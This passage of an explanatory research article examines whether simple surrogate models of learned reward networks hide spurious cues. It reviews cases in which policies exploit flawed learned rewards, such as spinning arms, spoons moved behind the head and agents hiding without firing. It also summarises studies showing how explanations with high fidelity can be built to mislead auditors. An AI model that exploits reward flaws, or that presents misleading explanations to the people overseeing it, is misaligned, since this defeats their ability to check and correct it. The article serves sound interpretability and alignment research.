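# Whether simple surrogates of learned reward functions hide the spurious cues the networks rely on

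## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that scores what it has just done. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for that number, so engineers use examples or human judgements to train a neural network, called a reward network, to produce it. The network's workings are spread over many numerical weights, so an analyst who wants to know what it rewards often fits a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. A surrogate might be a decision tree with a few branches.

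In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict from game frames when the player scores, and found that its output was most consistently sensitive to the on-screen score counter. Suppose an analyst fitted a tree to this network with "enemy hit" and "submarine surfaced" as its only inputs. Because points follow hits, the tree would reproduce the network's outputs well on ordinary play and look like a sensible account of the game, even though it omits the score counter.

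The analyst has learned from the tree only that, on those frames, a rule about hits and surfacing gives nearly the same numbers as the network. The network might output no reward for a hit if the counter froze, or a reward when nothing had happened if the counter changed by itself. The tree has no input for the counter, so it cannot represent either possibility.

### How a reward network gets its values

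The simplest method is regression. Engineers label each input with a reward and adjust the network's weights until its outputs come close to the labels, usually by reducing the squared difference. An input can be a single state of the environment, a transition from one state to the next, or a language model's response to a prompt. Michaud and colleagues trained their Atari networks this way. They let an expert policy play (a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions) and used the game's own reward as the label, which was 1 when a point was scored and 0 otherwise. The network's input was the four latest frames in greyscale. The researchers remark that one would expect such training to give more faithful rewards than learning from noisy human data. The labels contained no human error, so bad labels cannot explain the reliance on the score counter.

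Outside games and simulations, exact labels rarely exist. People find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such choices into a training signal. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write it for trajectories, which are sequences of states $s$ and actions $a$. The reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards of its steps, $r(\tau) = \sum r(s,a)$, and the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

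$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_B) - r(\tau_A))}}.$$

If the network's rewards add up to 2 for A and 3 for B, the formula gives B a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 3 instead of 1 raises that to 95 percent. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, which is the product of these probabilities over all labelled pairs. The same formula applies to language models, with two responses in place of the two trajectories.

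The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the trajectories are equally long. More important for an audit, each label applies to a whole trajectory and doesn't include the reason for the choice. Rewarding any input property that has a higher total in the preferred trajectories can therefore raise the likelihood, whether or not anyone preferred them because of that property.

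A spurious cue is a property that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not influence it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes. A system that learns from such drives may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although no driver brakes because of the light. Tien and colleagues similarly distinguish causal features, which influence the true reward, from nuisance variables, which do not. The two can correlate because they share a cause or because of how the data were collected.

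Ordinary testing does not expose a spurious cue, because test data from the same source contain the same correlation. In Tien and colleagues' three simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards ranked at least 92.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly, yet the policies trained on them scored poorly on the true reward. An analyst therefore needs something besides test accuracy to find out what a reward network depends on, and a surrogate is one candidate.

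### Surrogates, fidelity and residuals

To build a surrogate, the analyst runs the network on a set of inputs and records its outputs. The analyst then describes each input by a few human-readable properties, called concept features, such as "distance to target" or "enemy hit", and fits a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from these features. The fitting doesn't use the true reward, so a surrogate that closely matches a bad reward network is also a bad reward, but in readable form.

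The network and the surrogate usually receive different information. The Seaquest network received pixels, including the counter's, while the imaginary tree received two facts about the game. An omitted cue is a spurious cue that the network uses but the concept features leave out. Most of the difficulty with surrogates comes from omitted cues.

Some surrogates are global, meaning that one model covers all inputs. Others are local and cover only inputs close to a particular one. The best-known local method is LIME, which makes many slight variations of one input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies LIME to a policy by treating the choice of action in a state as a classification task, and uses rules as partial surrogates of the policy as a whole. LIME works the same way on a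 reward network, except that the output is a number instead of an action.

Two quantities describe how well a surrogate fits. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ and $g(x)$ for the surrogate's. The residual is the difference $f(x) - g(x)$, one number for each input. Fidelity condenses the residuals into a single figure for a stated set of inputs, most often the share of variance explained:

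$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x) - \bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's average output on the set. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output. A value of 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time.

The network might output 1 on 50 of 1,000 Seaquest transitions and 0 on the rest. If the tree outputs 0 on five of those 50 and agrees with the network everywhere else, the squared residuals add up to 5 and the squared deviations from the average to 47.5, so fidelity is about 0.89. Many analysts would accept that. The five misses may be harmless, or they may be the moments when the counter and the hits did not match, but fidelity is the same in both cases. The score also applies only to those 1,000 transitions. The same tree and network could disagree widely on frames with the counter painted over.

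R-squared has a further weakness when the outputs are rewards. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large positive constant doesn't change the policy the reward favours, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially. Yet a surrogate whose outputs were exactly twice the network's would score zero or less, while one that only swapped the rewards of the top two states might score close to one. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an agent would behave the same under the surrogate as under the network.

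A larger surrogate can be more faithful to the network but harder to interpret, though the evidence here comes from surrogates of policies, not reward functions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, discusses a soft decision tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to predict the actions of a neural policy. The tree did not match the network's performance. Making the tree deeper increased its expected reward in a Mario game but made its decision paths longer and harder to follow. More depth would not help with a cue omitted from the tree's features, unless those features happened to carry information about it.

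### Trees that learn from preferences directly

A separate line of work also produces small reward trees, but it trains them directly on the preference labels, with no network in between, so they are not surrogates.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) gives one such algorithm. The algorithm first converts the preference labels into a fitness estimate for each trajectory. Starting from a small tree, it then tries splits on every dimension of the state and action at every threshold that occurs in the data, applies the best one, and repeats until the tree reaches a maximum size. It measures the quality of a split by the residual sum of squares against the fitness estimates, which come from human choices rather than a network's output.

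Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, developed a method of this kind and found it broadly competitive with neural networks on demanding tasks. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) instead uses trees that train end to end by gradient descent, as neural networks do, and need no hand-made features. It offers evidence that such a tree can help people spot misalignment in the reward the tree itself has learned.

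*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines a tree with 17 leaves, learned for a simulated flight task in which one aircraft chases another. The tree uses all four features of the reference reward, and its predictions correlate with that reward at 0.903. But one leaf groups moments of very unequal quality, several of them with strongly negative reference rewards. A leaf gives everything in it the same value, so an agent trained on this tree would receive too much reward at the bad moments. This is a fault of the tree, and a network trained on the same preferences might share it or have quite different faults.

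Judging an explanation requires knowing which model supplies the reward. A tree trained on preferences is itself the reward function, so reading the tree shows how the reward is computed. The tree cannot use the score counter, or any proxy for it, unless that feature is among its inputs. A surrogate only describes a network, which still supplies the reward and may depend on inputs the surrogate never received. Success in finding faults in preference-trained trees is therefore little evidence that a surrogate would expose the same faults in a network.

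### Where the disagreement began

Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos proposed using surrogates to explain reward functions in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, the method fits decision trees to a given reward function and then ranks the features in two ways. The global ranking uses Gini importance, which adds up how much the tree's splits on each feature sort the data into more uniform groups. The local ranking uses LIME to explain the prediction for an individual state. Russell and Santos claimed that if the two rankings correlate well, an analyst can trust the features as explanations of the reward function.

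Comparing the rankings can catch a feature that ranks high across the whole data set but makes no difference at the states an analyst inspects, and so explains those states poorly. But two rankings can agree and still omit the same feature. In the Seaquest case, suppose both rankings cover only "enemy hit", "submarine surfaced" and "oxygen low". Both may well put "enemy hit" first, since the frames with a hit are also the frames in which the counter changes. Under the rule, the analyst would then trust the rankings, even though neither includes the counter, because it was not on the list of features to rank.

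It is unclear how far the 2019 work tested its rule on neural networks. Michaud and colleagues refer only to "a given reward function", and believed their paper was the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes Russell and Santos as applying standard methods from supervised learning, which does not settle the point either. It is safer to treat the agreement rule as a proposal than as a result about reward networks.

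Michaud and colleagues objected that the reward function "may harbor failure modes that are not captured in a simplified model", so they examined their networks directly instead of using a surrogate. They computed how strongly the output reacted to each input pixel, blurred parts of the image to see which ones changed the output, and tested the resulting hypotheses on hand-made inputs. Later work has also questioned the use of a simpler model. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* notes that a simple fitted model will usually not be equivalent to the original reward, and instead uses the structure of reward functions to make them easier to read. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert compare the rewards that a trajectory and an altered version of it receive.

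The 2020 paper is right that a model with fewer inputs can miss the effects of the inputs it leaves out. It does not claim that its own methods are complete, and it warns that they could give a false sense of security. It shows that a reward network can depend on a score counter, but it does not compare the two approaches on one network. Because it fits no tree to the network that used the counter, its experiments leave open whether a surrogate would have hidden or revealed that dependence.

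## Spurious cues that learned rewards have been found to use

Whether a surrogate would reveal a spurious cue depends partly on the cue. A score counter is easy to add to a list of features once somebody has noticed it. A missing object, a joint that turns too fast and the sign of a distance are harder to think of, and learned rewards have depended on all three. The documented cases come mostly from games and simulated robots, where researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. Some cases involve reward networks, and others involve small trees trained directly on preferences.

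### Networks trained on exact rewards

Michaud and colleagues started with a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 by moving onto a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network receives two 11 by 11 pixel greyscale images, one from before the move and one from after. The game's rule uses both images to check whether the agent, in the second, covers a goal visible in the first.

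The gradient showed that the output was far more sensitive to small pixel changes in the second image than in the first, so the network could hardly be applying the game's rule. The researchers guessed that it instead output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in the second image and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree in ordinary play because there is only one goal and the agent hides it by standing on it.

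The researchers used hand-made images to test whether the network rewarded reaching the goal or penalised visible goals. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they drew two goals and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it became strongly negative. The network had learned to penalise visible goals, and reaching the goal raised its output only because the goal then disappeared.

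Michaud and colleagues then used the same network in a grid with goals in both corners. There, it wrongly output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 the rest of the time. Yet a policy trained on these outputs earned almost as much true reward as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest value. The researchers also imagine a grid where the cue would do harm because an object removes every goal when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the true return would be zero.

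Blurring one patch of the screen at a time and recording how much the network's output changed showed that the network depended on Seaquest's score counter. That counter changes as soon as the game gives a reward, so the frames the network receives already contain the new digits. A network can predict the reward from the change in those pixels without telling one digit from another. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the most influential patch was usually the one around the ball. The training method was the same and Breakout also displays a score, but its counter changes one time step after the game gives the reward, which is too late for it to be useful as a cue.

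To confirm this, the researchers removed the counter from the screen and reran the same networks. The Breakout outputs did not change, while the Seaquest outputs became much noisier. The returns of policies trained on these networks are harder to interpret.

| Game and display | Return, policy trained on true reward | Return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
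| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

According to the last column, removing the counter helped the network that depended on it and slightly hurt the one that did not. Even the policies trained on the true reward did worse without the counter, so something besides the reward network must have changed. The policies may have used the display, or the runs may vary a lot. The noisy Seaquest network could still train a policy that beat random play, so it had learned something about the game besides the counter. An auditor who looks only for poor policy returns could therefore miss a cue that they would find by removing it from the network's input.

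### Preferences and inputs that should not matter

Tien and colleagues trained their reward networks on preferences in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 trajectories by mixing different amounts of random action into an expert policy. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

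They trained a small network on these pairs, trained a policy on the network's rewards, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. The last two columns of the table below give the total reward the network assigned to each policy.

| Task | Test accuracy on pairs | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Network's reward for its own policy | Network's reward for the true-reward policy |
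|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The network gave the worse policy the higher reward in all three tasks. Poor policy training alone would not explain this, so the learned reward was at fault.

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it at high speed. The true reward depends only on the distance between tip and target and on the size of the torques, so speed itself should not raise it. To find the cause, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input at every time step and compared it with the range over which that input varied. The learned reward rose only slightly with angular velocity, because fast states in the training data happened to have slightly higher rewards, but angular velocity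 varied over a very large range.

A cue can account for a tiny part of the output's variation on the training data and still determine what an optimised policy does. Suppose, for example, that the network adds 0.05 to the reward for each unit of speed, and speeds in the training data run from 0 to 4. Speed then changes the output by at most 0.2, which hardly affects any comparison. But a policy that reaches a speed of 100 collects an extra 5 at every step, which may be more than it could gain by touching the target.

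The researchers knew the formula for the true reward, so they could also remove the inputs it doesn't use. For Reacher these were the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates, which left the two torques and the offset between tip and target. Removing all the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose slightly when they were removed. The preferences therefore contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, but not enough to stop the network from using them.

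Other researchers plant a cue deliberately so that they know what to look for. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call a network's reliance on a spurious cue "reward confusion" and build six grid tasks to provoke it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. If an agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. During training, the goal in two other tasks is usually in one place, and the key the agent must fetch in the last task is usually yellow. The test versions break these correlations.

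In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. If every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, a network can fit all the labels using only colour. Their simulated experiment ties the colour of objects to their size in training and swaps the colours for the test. To discourage reliance on such cues, they ask for a reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the network so that its ranking depends on the part of its internal representation that matches the reason. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy under shifts in the data. The gain suggests that networks trained without reasons had relied on irrelevant features, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from colour.

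Reward models for language models also use similar spurious cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as examples.

### Relevant inputs used in the wrong way

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding. Tien and colleagues explain that the learned reward's main fault there involves a relevant input, the offset between the spoon and the mouth. The true reward uses the length of that offset, but the network's output also depended on its sign.

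Let $d$ be the spoon's front-to-back position in centimetres, which is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Leaving aside scale and the other inputs, the true reward behaves like $-|d|$ and the learned one like $d$. The two are equal in front of the mouth and at it, but 10 centimetres behind it the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons did little to distinguish the two. The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

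The error was visible in the gradient. A correct reward would rise with $d$ until the spoon reached the mouth and then fall, so its gradient would change sign there, but the network's gradient stayed positive almost throughout.

An auditor could therefore list every quantity in the true reward, establish that the network used nothing else, and still miss this kind of error. "Distance to mouth" names the right quantity for a person, but it omits the sign on which this network's output depended. The Reacher network had similar errors as well as its spurious dependence on speed. It rewarded an increase in one component of the offset from the target, and it rewarded torque at one joint where the true reward penalises it.

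Itch Scratching is also difficult because its reward depends on several inputs together. The robot earns credit for a scratch only if the tool touches the target, has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. The network received all the necessary measurements but did not learn how to combine them. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that scratched successfully. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made input called "scratched", which records whether the robot has just made a proper scratching motion.

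They suspect that the network instead learned simpler correlations, which involve few variables and hold throughout a trajectory. The gradients fit that explanation because they stayed roughly constant over time, whereas the importance of force or movement in a real scratch changes from moment to moment. The network also gave too much weight to the actions of two arm joints. The resulting policy turned the last part of the arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

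Reward networks can also come to rely on spurious cues when relevant inputs are missing. In another experiment on Feeding, the network received no information about the food. A policy trained on its rewards brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4.0 percent of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same information withheld, succeeded in 99.0 percent, so the task was still feasible. Without the food information, the network put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which should have affected the reward.

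The same study found a milder case in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. With 780 preferences, a bad policy scored higher on the learned reward than a policy trained on the true reward. With 7,140 the two scored about equally, and with 52,326 the policy trained on the true reward scored clearly higher. Preference learning seems safer when a single available input explains most of the reward.

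### Reward trees that exposed faults before training

Researchers found the faults described so far by using gradients, altered inputs or a trained policy. If a reward tree is small enough, a person can find some faults by inspecting it. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown tested this with gradient-trained trees.

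Their clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart slides along a track while balancing a pole. The synthetic labeller gave each step a reward of 1 if the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. It preferred the trajectory with the higher total. The training trajectories came from a random policy, under which the pole usually falls long before the cart nears its limit. The learned tree had three decision nodes, and plots of the nodes showed that they depended almost entirely on pole angle. No node contained a clear boundary for the cart's position.

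A policy trained on the tree's hard outputs scored 200.0, the same as a policy trained on the true reward, when the cart started near the centre. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, the tree's policy scored 7.7 and the true-reward policy 172.0. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because ordinary test runs don't reveal it. With a neural network trained on the same preferences, the score fell from 156.3 to 20.7. That drop is consistent with the network also ignoring the cart's position, but nobody examined the network to check, and its results at the edge varied widely between runs.

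The tree received the cart's position but barely used it, so its fault was neglecting a relevant input rather than relying on an irrelevant one. The training data hid this fault as they would hide a spurious cue, because pole angle and true reward moved together until someone placed the cart where position mattered.

For Atari games the trees take raw frames, and their decision nodes contain learned image filters instead of readable thresholds. To interpret each node, Kalra and Brown sorted frames by the probability that the node sends them left and looked at both ends of the list. In Breakout, frames with more missing bricks received more reward, and they found no evidence that the tree detected when the ball hits a brick. Missing bricks accumulate as the player scores, so rewarding them ranks whole trajectories much as the score does.

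In the same game, Michaud and colleagues' Breakout network depended on the ball. A likely reason for the difference is the type of label. Regression on the reward at each moment penalises a network that can't tell when a point occurs, while training on preferences over long trajectories doesn't require the network to learn that timing. The two studies also used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an auditor still cannot infer the cue from the game alone.

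In Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, the tree gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit a ship, and 0 to frames in which the ship had just exploded in a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown think the tree failed to distinguish the two events. Policies trained on the tree's rewards moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

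Policies trained on the baseline, a convolutional network, also hid in a corner. The researchers could see the problem in the tree before they trained any policy, but they discovered a problem with the network only from the policy's behaviour. This behaviour doesn't show that the network also confused the flashes, because any reward that undervalues hits could lead an agent to do this. The trees' readability came with lower scores. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, no version of the tree matched the network in either game. The best scored 29.3 against the network's 48.9 in Breakout, and 94.9 against 254.9 in Beam Rider.

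A fault can be even easier to spot when the inputs have names. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue collected preferences from 62 people, partly for a task in which a small car must drive to a goal. The car always starts facing right, so it reaches goals on the right more easily, and most successful trajectories showed it driving straight ahead. The learned tree correctly gave its highest reward for arriving at the goal. But farther away, it penalised the car for leaving a corridor about 1.6 units wide on either side of its starting line and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

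Anyone who reads that tree can see the threshold on vertical position and ask why it is there. Bewley and Lecue attribute the corridor to the way the environment starts each episode. They offer a similar hypothesis for a maze task, where the tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third of the maze and the agent often went no farther. Most trajectories that entered the upper third went on to reach the food at the end. Since the algorithm spreads the credit for a trajectory evenly over its time steps, it could not single out the last steps as the ones that mattered.

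None of these trees is a surrogate fitted to a network. Kalra and Brown propose, as future work, distilling existing reward networks with known faults into trees like theirs, and they cite Tien and colleagues' networks among the candidates. Nobody appears to have published that experiment by October 2026, although a small study could easily have been missed. Work on surrogates still tends to concern policies. For instance, *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and regression models to game-playing policies and measures fidelity by how often surrogate and policy choose the same action.

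### How reliably a network learns the cue

Two networks trained in the same way may depend on different cues. Chen and colleagues ran each of their experiments with several random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. On a task where the agent must cross a row of lava to reach its goal, standard preference learning gave a mean return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83 across five seeds. They attribute the spread to the seeds in which the learned reward favoured the spurious goal. In a follow-up with 25 seeds, 6 runs of the standard method failed. An audit of one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained from a different seed, even on the same kind of data.

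Their own method picks the trajectories whose ranking should be most informative to the network and sorts them into a single order, so each answer from a person implies many further comparisons. It failed in 2 of 25 runs, but the difference from 6 failures is too small to be conclusive ($p = 0.082$). A run counted as a failure whenever its average return was 10 or less, so the count alone does not show that every failed network used the cue the designers had planted.

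More data helps, though sometimes only in large amounts. Chen and colleagues' method started from 150 labelled pairs and used another 150 questions for sorting. The standard method still failed on some seeds with 900 pairs and needed 1,500 to become as consistent. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, going from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent in Feeding, but only from 4.0 to 10.0 percent in Reacher and from 0 to 1.3 percent in Itch Scratching.

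Results conflict on whether it helps to collect fresh preferences on the trained policy's own behaviour. These preferences ought to be more useful, because the cue and the true reward diverge in that behaviour. Tien and colleagues added preferences on 10 new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, updating the network and the policy each time, but the policy still performed poorly. Bewley and Lecue had more success with trees and a single human participant. When they spread the same number of labels over more of training, the high-reward region in the maze shrank to fit the food, and in a lunar landing task the tree began to penalise fast descents. They made only two such runs per task, and their trees are far simpler than a network, so this is weak evidence that the approach would repair a reward network.

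Closeness to the true reward on the training data doesn't show which networks are sound either. Tien and colleagues measured it with EPIC, a distance between reward functions designed to predict how well policies will perform without having to train them. They compared two reward networks for the Feeding task, one trained on perfect labels and the other on labels from a simulated user who sometimes chose the worse trajectory. On the training data, the network with noisy labels was closer to the true reward, at 0.136 against 0.165. On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther away, at 0.164 against 0.130. A larger network was likewise closer than a smaller one on the training data but farther away on the visited states.

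### Newer reward models for robots

Many robotics groups now use large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to score videos of robots at work. There is less evidence about which spurious cues these models use. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes reward models trained on large robot datasets as prone to overfitting on appearance, so that they misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same thing. It makes this point while reviewing earlier work and does not isolate a particular visual property.

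*D&A* (2026) asked general-purpose models to rate, frame by frame, how far a robot had progressed with an instruction. The ratings were usually reasonable when an expert demonstration matched the instruction, but when the robot did the task badly or wrongly, the models often assumed success. In one case, the paper paired a video with the opposite instruction, "unfold the shirt", and GPT-5.3's reasoning included a short program that scored each frame by its average pixel difference from the previous one. Such a program rewards movement, whether or not the shirt unfolds. However, GPT-5.3 had not been trained to output robot rewards, so it is not a reward network in the sense used here. The example also relies on the model's written reasoning, as no test varied the movement while holding the rest of the video fixed.

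*RoboReward* (2026) documents errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave a failed attempt to open a drawer 5 out of 5 and a successful attempt 2 out of 5. It also gave full marks to a robot that should have placed a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. *RoboReward* does not link any of these errors to a particular property of the input, so they could come from a spurious cue or from misperception of the video.

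## What a surrogate does with a cue missing from its features

When an analyst leaves a cue out of the concept features, the surrogate is still fitted to match the network's outputs as closely as possible, so a concept that usually accompanies the cue takes over part of the cue's effect. Algebra gives the size of that part for any model, including a reward network. The experiments on the subject used classifiers and risk scores, so they illustrate the algebra but don't show how often this matters for reward networks.

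### Where the cue's effect goes

Suppose that the network's output is the sum of a part that depends on the concepts $c$ and a part that depends on the omitted cue $z$:

$$f(x) = u(c) + v(z).$$

The surrogate receives only $c$, so it must give the same output for all inputs with the same concept values. Within such a group of inputs, $u(c)$ is constant and $v(z)$ varies. The single number with the smallest average squared error is the group's average output, so the best possible surrogate is

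$$g^*(c) = u(c) + E[v(z) \mid c],$$

where $E[v(z) \mid c]$ is the average contribution of the cue among inputs with those concept values. The residual is the rest:

$$f(x) - g^*(c) = v(z) - E[v(z) \mid c].$$

The part of the cue's effect that can be predicted from the concepts appears in the surrogate as an effect of the concepts, and only the rest is left in the residual. If the cue and the concepts interact rather than having additive effects, the best surrogate is still the average output at each value of the concepts $c$, but the two effects can no longer be cleanly separated.

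In a simplified example, the Seaquest network outputs 1 when the score counter changes and 0 otherwise, so $u(c)$ is zero. Of 1,000 transitions, 50 contain a hit. The counter changes in 48 of these and in 2 of the other 950. A tree whose only feature is "enemy hit" outputs 48/50, or 0.96, after a hit and 2/950, or about 0.002, otherwise. Its fidelity is 0.92, and it makes the network look as if it rewards hits, although the network ignores them.

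The same split sets an upper limit on fidelity:

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(v(z) \mid c)]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The numerator is the average variance of the cue's contribution among inputs with the same concept values. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) uses this quantity as a version of R-squared that assumes no particular shape for the relationship. No surrogate built on these features, however large, can do better than this quantity allows on the inputs as a whole.

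An analyst can fit a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many deep trees), to the same concept features. This ceiling model estimates how closely any surrogate using those features could match the network. If the simple surrogate does much worse than the ceiling model, it is too simple. If the ceiling model does badly despite plenty of data, the features lack something the network uses.

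### Independent, determined and correlated cues

If the cue is independent of the concepts, $E[v(z) \mid c]$ is a constant, so the surrogate recovers $u(c)$ correctly and all the variation due to the cue goes into the residual. If the cue has a large effect, this leaves a gap in fidelity that a larger surrogate cannot close.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, had such a gap in their features when they fitted surrogates to COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county, but they did not know which inputs the score uses. More flexible models barely reduced the root-mean-square error, which was 2.11 points for a linear model, 2.01 for an additive model with a separate curve for each feature, and 2.02 for a random forest.

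Tan and colleagues concluded that missing features were a more pressing problem than sample size, which could also have explained the gap because the data covered fewer than 7,000 people. Adding 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on as few as 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

They also devised a test that needs the true outcomes. They trained one model to reproduce the score and another to predict the outcome from the same features, then checked whether the two models' errors were correlated. A feature that influences the score, helps to predict the outcome and is missing from the data should increase both models' errors in the same cases. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other risk scores. With a reward network, the true reward would replace the outcome. The test could then miss a spurious cue that doesn't help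 to predict the true reward once the concepts are known.

In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove that for any finite list of criteria for scoring language-model responses, some reward has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria. The best weighted sum therefore predicts that reward no better than a constant does. An analyst who fitted a weighted sum to such a reward would at least notice the failure, because fidelity would be zero. The proof doesn't show that trained networks compute such rewards, and it covers only weighted sums. For example, the square of a concept can have zero correlation with the concept, yet a tree could reproduce much of the square with two splits.

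In the opposite case, the concepts fully determine the cue on the available data, so the residual is zero everywhere. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, using two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are always equal. The model outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$ and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$, so they always agree. More data of the same kind would not help, because $x_1$ would equal $x_2$ in every new case.

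The grid-world network that Michaud and colleagues trained, which penalised visible goals, is close to this case. In the network's own environment, a surrogate with the single feature "agent on goal" would have fitted its outputs almost perfectly.

Most cues fall between these extremes and are merely correlated with the concepts. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested such a case with a rule-based classifier that labels defendants as risky or not risky for bail. The data covered about 32,000 people and 37 features, and the classifier was objectionable because it used race and gender. They built three explanations of it and measured fidelity as the share of held-out defendants on whom explanation and classifier agreed. An explanation that used race and gender reached 98.9 percent, while two that left both out reached 97.3 and 98.2 percent, so omitting these features lowered fidelity by as little as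 0.7 points.

That difference in fidelity was far too small to make a reader suspicious. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 law students either the classifier or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1 percent of those who saw the classifier said yes, compared with 70 and 88 percent of those who saw the two explanations without race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is large. The researchers built these explanations to mislead, but an analyst who lists only sensible features could produce a similar one by accident.

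Testing the surrogate on fresh data from the same source doesn't solve the problem. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) deliberately fitted surrogates that treated two groups of people more equally than the classifiers they explained. With logistic regression, they could cut the measured unfairness by at least half while keeping fidelity above 81 percent on COMPAS data and above 90 percent on three other datasets. Fidelity was about as high for people outside the sample used to fit the surrogates. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that changes in fidelity alone are not a workable way to detect such manipulation.

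### Different networks, nearly the same surrogate

A linear example shows how much can hide behind a good fit. Let there be one concept $c$ and one omitted cue $z$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The network computes

$$f = a\,c + b\,z.$$

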